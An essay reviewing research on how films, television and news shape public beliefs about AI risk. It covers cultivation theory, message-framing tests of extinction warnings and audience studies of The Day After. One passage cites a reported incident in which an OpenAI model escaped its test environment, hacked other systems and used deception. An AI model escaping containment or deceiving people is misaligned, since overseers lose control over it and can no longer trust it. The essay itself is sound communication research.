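Cultivation researchers have published so many studies that the average result is fairly clear. *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, a 1997 review by Morgan and Shanahan, found an average correlation of 0.09 between viewing and the beliefs that television might cultivate. A much larger analysis in 2021, by Morgan, Shanahan and Erik Hermann, pooled 3,842 results from 406 independent samples. The average correlation was 0.107, and it had stayed about the same since the 1970s.

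An r of 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in a belief, sounds negligible. But take a population in which half of all people hold some belief, and divide it into two equal halves, one of heavier and one of lighter viewers. If the correlation between being in the heavier half and holding the belief is 0.1, then 55% of the heavier viewers hold it, compared with 45% of the lighter viewers. (If 0.1 is instead the correlation between exact hours of viewing and strength of belief, and both follow bell curves, splitting each in the middle gives about 53% and 47%.)

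If television caused the whole ten-point gap, and the lighter half began watching as much as the heavier half, the belief would spread from 50% of the population to 55%, adding about 13 million adults in the United States. Persuading everyone who bought a cinema ticket for *The AI Doc* would add about 106,000. The best argument for taking cultivation seriously is that a weak influence on nearly everyone can outweigh a strong influence on a small audience.

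This view, however, depends on television having caused the gap, which the averages can't establish. The 2021 analysis also found larger effects in smaller samples. That often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the real average may be somewhat below 0.1.

### Hirsch's objection and two others

The best-known attack came from the sociologist Paul Hirsch, who reanalysed the General Social Survey data in 1980. Gerbner's team had usually adjusted for one characteristic at a time, comparing heavy and light viewers among college graduates, for example, and separately among women. Hirsch adjusted for several characteristics at once and found that the link between viewing and belief almost disappeared. Fear also did not rise steadily with hours watched. People who watched no television were more fearful than light viewers, and those who watched eight hours or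 more were less fearful than ordinary heavy viewers.

Gerbner and colleagues had already conceded in April 1980 that controlling for several characteristics at once might remove the apparent evidence for cultivation. Their newer analyses did control for many characteristics together, but within groups, such as people with or without a college education. They answered Hirsch by pointing to mainstreaming, in which viewing can make one group more mistrustful and another less so. The two effects can then cancel out and leave an overall correlation near zero.

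This can happen, as the programmers and teachers illustrate. But as a defence of the theory it is suspiciously convenient, because researchers can count a rise, a fall or no overall change as support. Looking for mainstreaming is a fair test only if they say in advance which groups should converge and on which belief.

Another objection is that fear may lead people to watch more television, or that something else may cause both. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) surveyed people in Toronto and found that those in high-crime neighbourhoods watched more television and felt more afraid. When they controlled for local crime, the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared, although some link remained in the high-crime part of the city.

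A panel study can partly answer this objection. Gerbner's team followed 349 schoolchildren in New Jersey and reported that heavy viewing heightened their apprehension a year later. This makes it less likely that fear came first. It doesn't rule out other influences, such as anxious parents who keep their children indoors with the television on, and the sample was small and limited to teenagers from one school system.

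Television has also changed. Gerbner's team described it as a ritual that most viewers used "nonselectively", which was reasonable when three networks supplied nearly everything. A Netflix subscriber can now watch only one genre. Hermann and his co-authors could reply that the average effect has persisted through cable, the internet and streaming. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 460 results from 66 samples of social media users and found an average correlation of 0.123, slightly higher than for television.

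Those results don't fully answer the objection. In the 2021 analysis, beliefs were linked more strongly to total viewing than to viewing of particular genres, but the link with total viewing had weakened over time. On social media, exposure to specific content had the stronger link. What people choose to watch therefore seems to matter more than it used to. Recommendation algorithms also make reverse causation harder to rule out. Someone who is worried about AI and watches one video on extinction will probably be recommended more like it. Worry and exposure would then rise together even if the videos persuaded nobody, so 0.12 on a modern platform is weaker evidence of influence than the same figure from 1979.

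### Which messages about AI recur

Hollywood has shown AI turning against humans since at least 1968, when the computer HAL attacked its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the *Terminator* films, a defence system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity, and machines also revolt in the *Matrix* series and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Other fictional machines are friendly, such as Data in *Star Trek*. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, noted that earlier writers thought menacing machines dominated, but that none had counted them systematically. Research on AI in fiction therefore still lacked the kind of count with which Gerbner began.

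News coverage of AI used to be more positive. In stories from March to October 2020, Brewer and colleagues found that 55% presented AI as a source of social progress and 33% presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology whose effects people can't contain. Those stories predate ChatGPT, and the balance may well be different now. Recent documentaries also cover the race between companies, usually with the same few people explaining it. Sam Altman, for example, appears in *The AI Doc*, Nick Holt's film and Oprah Winfrey's television special.

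These sources disagree about whether AI will be good for people, but nearly all of them present it as enormously powerful. If cultivation works, it should strengthen the belief that AI is powerful more than any other. A viewer could absorb that belief from Peter Diamandis as easily as from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and might then become either more frightened or more enthusiastic.

Fiction also repeats a particular version of the danger. A film plot needs a villain, so Skynet wants to destroy people. Jeffrey Ladish's argument in *The AI Doc* doesn't depend on an AI hating people. Someone who has watched killer robots since childhood may find an AI takeover easy to picture but still misunderstand why researchers fear one.

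### Fiction, news and beliefs about AI

In the best early test, Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often people followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about technology. They also measured support for AI by asking about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

Neither science fiction viewing nor total television viewing predicted a change in support. Six months may be too short to detect an effect that builds over decades, but such an effect should already have made lifelong science fiction fans differ from other people in the first round of questions, and they didn't. After adjustments for politics, education, religion and other factors, people who watched more science fiction were, if anything, very slightly more favourable to AI. This counts against the view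 that *Terminator* turned the public against the technology. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee (2017) did find, in another national American sample, that exposure to science fiction was one of the predictors of fear of robots and AI, but they questioned people only once.

Technology news did predict change in the American panel. People who followed it nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favourable to AI, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it. This converts to roughly 0.09 on the scale used in the cultivation meta-analyses, close to the usual figure. The direction also fits, since the coverage was mostly positive. People who follow technology news may be enthusiasts who would have warmed to AI anyway. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that repeated exposure shapes views of AI, in this case by reducing opposition to it.

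Science fiction may matter more in combination with other influences. Viewing it was more strongly associated with a loss of support among people who talked more about technology, and with a gain among those who followed more technology news. These patterns added less than 1% to the variation that the researchers could explain. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2021, support for AI was lowest among people who received a Pandora's box message together with menacing pictures, such as ones of Skynet or Ultron.

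All of that work came before ChatGPT. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed Dutch adults through most of 2023 in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, with 1,212 usable respondents at the start of the year and 750 by the autumn. They collected 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT and used each person's choice of news outlets to estimate how much of this coverage, and what kind, that person had seen. Among people who hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT, an estimated 54% of those with fairly high news exposure would learn of it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure.

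But exposure made no detectable difference to how large an effect people expected ChatGPT to have on society, or whether they expected the effect to be good. Over the study, people came to expect a smaller and slightly better effect. This fits agenda-setting better than cultivation, because the news drew people's attention to ChatGPT without detectably changing their opinions of it. It also counts against the idea that repeated coverage makes AI seem more powerful. However, the study lasted less than a year, and the articles were not especially alarming. The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell during that time.

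Interviews help explain why people can know a frightening story well and not believe it. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half of them conducted before ChatGPT's release and half in 2024 and 2025. None of the students was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction, yet 50 mentioned science fiction without prompting. Of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them, seven brought it up anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is close to Gerbner's idea that a message can be so common that people absorb it without watching any particular film.

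The students could describe an AI catastrophe vividly but struggled to describe a good future in any detail. Few expected the catastrophe. They typically thought that films exaggerated a real problem, and placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss genuine warnings because they sound like film plots. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Sixty educated young people in one city can't represent a population, but their answers suggest that researchers should ask separately whether people can imagine an AI takeover and whether they think one is likely.

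### How to test the theory on AI risk

The two views lead to different expectations about what a researcher should find.

| Where to look | If a single film matters most | If repeated exposure matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The weeks after a major release | Viewers' beliefs change noticeably | Hardly anything changes |
| Several months later | The change has begun to fade | Beliefs hold steady while the messages continue |
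| Differences between individuals | People who saw the film differ from similar people who didn't | People differ by their total exposure, whichever films they saw |
| Differences between groups | Groups change according to who watched | Groups that began far apart become more alike |

Existing opinion polls can't separate these possibilities. More people now mention extinction without prompting when pollsters ask about AI, but films, news reports and the technology have all changed at once. A better study would follow the same people for at least five years and, with their permission, record what they watch and read instead of asking them to remember it. It would ask about extinction and loss of control by name. It would also have to adjust for earlier beliefs, interest in technology and use of AI all at the same time, as Hirsch insisted.

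Researchers would also need a continuous count of the messages, and parts of one exist. For *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), researchers at the University of Málaga built an index of AI anxiety from 1,682 headlines that ten newspapers published before and after ChatGPT's launch. Headlines alone don't show what a Netflix subscriber sees, so the count would also have to include drama, documentaries and recommended videos.

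About 800 people would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 in a single survey. If careful controls reduced it to 0.03, the researchers would need nearly 9,000, and even more to tell whether particular groups were converging. A new documentary released during the study would let them test both views on the same people. If its viewers' beliefs changed sharply and stayed changed for a year, while years of other AI stories made no difference, cultivation would be the wrong explanation. If beliefs instead followed total exposure, and people's exposure rose before their worry did, the opening weekend of *The AI Doc* would be a poor measure of its effect.

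## The view that extinction is the wrong message

Some campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe think the message is a bigger problem than how much people watch. They believe warnings of human extinction leave the public unmoved, and that campaigners would achieve more by talking about harms people already recognise, such as those to jobs and children. Critics of AI's present harms add that talk of extinction does damage by drawing attention away from those harms. Others reply that people can't support the right policies until somebody tells them plainly what the danger is.

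### What a frame is

All of them disagree about framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue to make a particular definition, cause or remedy stand out. Researchers use the word for two different things.

An equivalence frame gives the same facts in different words. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When they said that 400 people would die for certain, which is the same outcome, only 22% did. A filmmaker could do something similar with AI by describing a 5% chance of extinction as a 95% chance of survival.

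Emphasis frames stress different aspects of a subject, so they also give audiences different facts. One film might follow a translator who has lost work, and another might follow engineers who can't explain what their model is doing. If the two audiences form different opinions, the cause may be the emphasis or the different facts they learned. Documentaries rely almost entirely on emphasis frames, so there is no reason to expect a film to match the huge effect of the disease experiment.

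The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk". The first term is easier to understand but narrower, because existential risk usually includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

In the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a frame promotes "a particular problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". Entman's example was American news during the Cold War, when journalists often presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them and favoured American support for the other side. The main frames in recent AI documentaries differ on the same four points.

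| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectant parenthood | A child may inherit a dangerous world | Left open | Adults owe children a future | Parents should act together |
| Arms race | Companies build faster than they can make AI safe | Competition | Blame is shared | A treaty or common limits |
| Corporate power | A few firms gain wealth and control | Executives and weak laws | The firms are to blame | Liability and regulation |
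| Doom against utopia | Nobody knows which future will come | The technology itself | Left to the viewer | Careful steering |

*The AI Doc* uses all of these frames, and they don't fit together perfectly. If competition traps everyone, Sam Altman is partly a victim of it, but under the corporate power frame he is one of the people responsible.

The public would probably accept a message about corporate power more readily than one about extinction. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in six chosen states, anonymous quotations about AI, none of which mentioned extinction. Of those surveyed, 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite, while 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The most, 60%, agreed with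 Pope Leo XIV, but he had asked AI's builders for justice and "a genuine reverence for life", which few people would oppose.

### Why a warning of extinction might fail

The fullest case against the extinction message comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who give three psychological reasons. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling harder to their existing view of the world, so a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get people's attention but then be dismissed. But the theory is less secure than it used to be, because 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of its classic findings for the *Many Labs 4* project and failed.

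The second reason is that people badly underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months. After five years, it will be 1,024 times as great, but someone who expects each half-year to add the same amount as the first would predict 11 times. This could help explain why the students in Budapest placed an AI catastrophe 100 to 200 years away. It explains a lack of urgency better than it explains disbelief, since a person can accept that AI might become uncontrollable without knowing how fast it is improving.

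The third reason is that people remember information better when they can connect it with themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, which may be why suicides linked to chatbots led to many more searches than warnings of extinction did. However, the original research was about memory, so it doesn't show that a personal connection makes people sign petitions. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred all three mechanisms from research on other topics and have no direct experiments on AI.

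People who think extinction is the wrong message also have to account for *The Day After*, which they accept was an effective warning about nuclear weapons. They say it worked because Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory in 1983. That supports their argument about personal reference, but the film's success weakens their argument about the fear of death. Nuclear war reminds people of death at least as strongly as AI does, so the fear of death alone can't make a warning fail.

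### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

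The theme of jobs came first. The theme of children also did very well, and its three messages performed similarly. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth.

This method, maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if they could, but it measures only relative preference. In the simplest scoring system, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling. Each question adds one point and removes one, so the total across all 18 messages is always zero. One of the six themes therefore has to finish first and another last, regardless of how many of them would send people out to protest.

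The results also don't show whether anybody's beliefs changed. Respondents judged what would move them to act, but nobody checked whether they did. The focus groups give some reason to doubt that they would, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own employment with politics. They tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the mental health average, which was about zero without it. A better-written message might similarly have raised the score for extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also part of catastrophic AI risk, did moderately well, so only the more abstract part of that risk came last.

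Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and a third author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They share the fear of extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme look ineffective, but they also had a strategy to recommend.

A documentary can also combine themes that the test kept separate. Daniel Roher approaches extinction through the expected birth of a baby, and Nick Holt's film puts Megan Garcia's loss alongside the AI race. The results for messages about children suggest that starting with a child is sensible, but a test of short statements can't show whether viewers would follow a film from one subject to the other.

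Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence on that point. In July and August 2026, the research firm played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women and measured their reactions as they listened. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and finally to regulation. In the first round, the script supported the section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

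For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely. Still, the result fits the argument about reference points but undermines the conclusion campaigners drew from it. Extinction may have been a poor message in 2025 partly because there were so few real incidents to cite, and a film released now can cite more.

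Polls also differ from those that Trippenbach and colleagues used, in which concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a potential threat to human survival at 73% in September, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Another film arguing that the danger is real would tell these voters something they already believe.

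### Making a distant danger feel close

If the problem is that extinction feels remote, a filmmaker could try to make it feel closer. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far away an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this distance with software that helps people write a story about their own lives. Users describe their circumstances, and the software generates a plausible event and suggests phrases as they write about what happens next.

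They ran two randomised experiments, neither about AI risk. In the first, 1,007 Americans each did one of three tasks. Some wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding, some read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured, and the rest used the software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

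| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The software made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes substantially only for satellites. Familiarity is one likely reason, since people who already knew about science funding hardly changed their attitudes towards it, while those who knew little changed them somewhat. Ashkinaze and colleagues also used different attitude questions in the second experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

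A documentary resembles the expert's story more than the software, because every viewer sees the same thing. As a rough estimate from subtracting the table's rows, the expert's story raised closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations compared with irrelevant writing, but moved policy attitudes by only −0.06 and 0.13. So a fixed story can make a problem feel much closer to people while barely changing their views on policy.

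Appeals to family feeling may not help as much as Roher would hope, either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people received climate messages written as if from the future. The letters stirred emotion but didn't make people more willing to act, and a letter from a future child worked no better than one from an unrelated person. The researchers also cautiously suggested that presenting contrasting futures in a single message might make the good one seem less achievable. If so, a film that weighs doom against utopia could have the same effect, although a short letter about the climate is very different from a feature film about AI.

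### Does extinction distract from present harms?

The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms is separate from the claim that they don't persuade people. A film could persuade everyone that AI might kill them and thereby leave them less concerned about biased hiring software. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds the objection that wealthy countries worry about a danger to themselves while misinformation has already harmed poorer ones.

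*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, for example, which in turn draw attention away from those harms. The argument holds only if each supposed effect exists, was caused by talk of extinction and really distracts people. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it attracted money and also made more people afraid. The argument is stronger when applied to executives who warn of catastrophe while lobbying for self-regulation, because they could well divert lawmakers from current problems.

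Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

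The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they were running. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

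Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. These results suggest there is no large or consistent distraction, but they are less clear than the paper's title implies. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

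Separate ratings are also a fairly weak test of distraction, because attention is limited but a person can still rate every danger nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings too, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

The trade-off is more obvious for institutions than for individuals. A channel that commissions one film about AI a year has to choose its subject, and a regulator with ten inspectors can't send them everywhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from other AI risks. It leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which surveys of viewers can't settle.

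In experiments, five headlines about existential risk were enough to change what people believed about AI. Such messages still came last when people chose what would make them act. These findings are compatible because people can believe a message without seeing it as a reason to write to Congress. Another experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), also included a "Doomsday" reading packet, but its main subject was human-like language.

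### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt, argued in its communications strategy that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required" (MIRI, 2024). It fears that legislators who don't believe in the danger will bargain a law down until it no longer prevents anything.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives four objections to leading with other harms. People notice when someone's stated concern isn't their real one. Candour is better received than many campaigners expect. There may be too little time to move the public gradually from deepfakes to superintelligence. Finally, solving one problem may do nothing about another. For example, a law against deepfakes wouldn't stop a company from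 building an AI that it can't control.

Policies that sound alike pose the same danger. Engagious found that its participants supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, which seems like a good reason to leave catastrophe out of the message. One of the six was a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off their AI in a crisis. MIRI also asks for an "off-switch", but it means international controls that would let governments halt dangerous development everywhere. A campaign could win strong public support for company kill switches without bringing those international controls any closer.

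California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from experience whether to talk about extinction. The bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says the drafters ignored advice to be much more explicit about extinction. Politicians then discussed AI regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established companies, which Soares takes to mean that they saw the bill as ordinary industry regulation. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares admits that the evidence didn't favour either explanation.

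Trippenbach and colleagues answer the charge of winning the wrong policies by arguing that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to measures that would also be useful against larger dangers. These include safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. Environmental politics grew in a similar way out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign built on anger about chatbots might stall at age limits for their use, or provoke the industry into organising against it.

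Much of this disagreement is about what it would take to make AI safe. If testing and audits would make advanced systems safe enough, a campaign about children could achieve most of what is needed without mentioning extinction. If only a worldwide halt would work, governments seem unlikely to accept the sacrifice unless they believe in the danger. Someone who is unsure what safety requires should also be unsure about the best message, and polls can't remove that doubt.

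The plain message has won support from some politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians on extinction since November 2024, and over 100 lawmakers support its campaign. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would make the government report on superintelligent AI as a possible cause of emergencies. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. Politicians also risk little by supporting a campaign, and those who agreed to a briefing may have been unusually open to the subject. ControlAI could answer each lawmaker's doubts in person, whereas a documentary is the same for every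 viewer.

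## What nuclear war films did to their audiences

AI campaigners who want their own *Day After* assume that the original changed people's minds. This assumption can be checked because researchers studied the film's audience more closely than the audience of almost any other film about a catastrophe.

*The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on Sunday 20 November 1983, was a drama, not a documentary. It follows farmers, doctors and airmen in Kansas and Missouri who carry on with their lives as a crisis in Germany gets worse. Most of them die after a nuclear exchange, many slowly. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, in a country of 234 million. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, said in GBH's *Forty years after "The Day After"* (2023) that drama reached more people than news programmes about the arms race did.

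### Why researchers were ready

The film drew public attention weeks before it aired. Members of the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop building up their arsenals, obtained advance copies and planned viewing parties. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives who hadn't seen the film predicted public hysteria. ABC sent out an eight-page viewers' guide, and Education Week (1983) described a teachers' group that had prepared questions for class discussions afterwards.

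Social scientists knew the broadcast date in advance, could count on a large audience and had predictions to test, so many questioned people beforehand. In Knoxville, Tennessee, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults before the broadcast and 232 after it. For their paper *The Day After*, Cross and Saxe (1984) surveyed 435 people around Boston. These samples are small, and with 92 people, chance alone can shift a percentage by ten points either way.

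The film's publicity made the studies possible but also harder to interpret. By the time most teams asked their first questions, people had already been reading about the film and perhaps thinking about nuclear war more than usual.

### What changed and what didn't

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reported the cleanest test of the film's own effect. Researchers telephoned people across the country on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before it and 418 after it, which left almost no time for other news to affect the answers. Support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, and beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be did not change. With samples of that size, support for the freeze could differ by about five points in either direction by chance, so the results rule out a large shift in opinion but not a small one.

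Answers did change on one question Adams's team asked, which was whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic rival for the presidency. The share who refused to name either man rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. The published version, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

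An 11-point shift is too large to attribute to chance, even if the researchers had asked twenty questions. But the film may not have caused it. Right after the film, ABC interviewed George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, who said that preventing nuclear war had been the basis of American policy for decades. Some of the people who answered the later calls had presumably just heard him.

Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after, without telling them what the study was about. Only those who watched the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their attitudes to arms control stayed the same.

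Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found more change. They surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and questioned the same people again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more, and their estimates of its probability changed. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They had less faith in their own power to help prevent a war, but were more likely to say they intended to take anti-nuclear action, especially if they had seen the film.

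These results seem to conflict with those of Adams's team, which found no change in efficacy or in the perceived likelihood of war. Timing could explain much of the difference. Everyone Adams's team telephoned had already lived through weeks of publicity, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and so measured the combined effect of the film and much of the controversy. Many of the changes they found also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Both teams' results are what we would expect if the publicity caused most of the changes.

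Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and this news could also have made anybody feel less able to prevent a war. It explains the students' anxiety less well, because those who missed the film had heard the same news.

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed these and many other studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She cited 14 papers that had looked for an effect on nuclear policy preferences, some within minutes of the broadcast and some months later, and none had found one. Fiske listed the results without pooling them into one estimate, and several of the samples were too small to detect much. Still, it is hard to see how so many teams could have missed a ten-point shift in support.

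| | Adams | Nelson and Slem | Schofield and Pavelchak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 928 adults, different people before and after | 370 students | Households, same people before and after |
| First questions | Same evening | 8 days before | 2 weeks before |
| Feelings about war | – | More anxious, viewers only | More passive and depressed |
| Sense of efficacy | No change | – | Fell |
| Arms policy | No change | No change | No change, according to Fiske |

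The film did affect how people pictured a nuclear war. According to Fiske, researchers including Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) found that people became much gloomier about food, shelter, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. Less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry about war more than before.

Fiske describes the main effect as increased salience, but the studies mostly measured how often people thought about nuclear war, not how they ranked it against other issues. Both viewers and non-viewers reported thinking about it more, and this effect faded after several weeks. The emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks.

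### Who picked up the telephone

Some viewers took action, usually in modest ways. They rang a toll-free anti-nuclear number and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who opposed nuclear weapons. Fiske found that these viewers mainly wanted information. The doctors had cleared their diaries for distressed callers, and one operator told a reporter, "We anticipated a panic," but the crisis lines stayed largely quiet.

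According to Overpeck, the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, while Fiske concluded that there was no flood of calls. Both may be right, since a few thousand calls would keep a switchboard busy and still come from a tiny fraction of the audience. ABC reported about 1,000 calls to its switchboards, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

Officials had prepared for the calls. The Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983) include a script for operators to thank callers and tell them that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war. Operators then sorted callers' opinions under headings, including fear caused by the film. Many sheets record only a handful of calls under each heading.

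These figures leave out people who joined a local group at a viewing party. More than 500 people attended a candlelit vigil in Lawrence, the Kansas town destroyed in the film. But the movement had been organising for years, and some of those at the vigil would surely have turned out for another event. Activists successfully attached their cause to the film, although researchers had less success in finding people whom it had turned into activists.

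### Why opinions on policy hardly moved

Most viewers already agreed with the film's most obvious message. Fiske put support for a mutual freeze at 77%, with little difference by sex, income or age. If the film had persuaded a fifth of the remaining 23%, support would have risen by less than five points, which Adams's team could easily have missed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because opinion also barely changed where it could have changed a lot. In 1987, ABC showed *Amerika*, a drama series about life under Soviet occupation that conservatives hoped would answer *The Day After*. It had similarly little effect, despite its opposite politics. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reported that Adams again polled people before and after the broadcast. Among those who watched, the share who thought military spending was too high went from 45% to 42%, and the share who thought it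 was too low stayed at 15%.

Nelson and Slem offered a better explanation. In their first questionnaire, students' views on arms control were linked to their beliefs about Soviet intentions and about whether nuclear superiority mattered, and the film addressed neither subject. A viewer could be horrified by nuclear war and still think that a large arsenal was the best way to prevent it.

The film's political ambiguity was partly deliberate. ABC wanted an "apolitical" film, advertisers were nervous, and a line about American missiles in Europe was cut from the script. No character takes a political position. Reagan could therefore say, two days after the broadcast, that nuclear war would be horrible, "which is why we're doing what we're doing". Supporters of the nuclear freeze drew the opposite lesson. A television programme followed two politically active families, and the film confirmed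 what each already thought.

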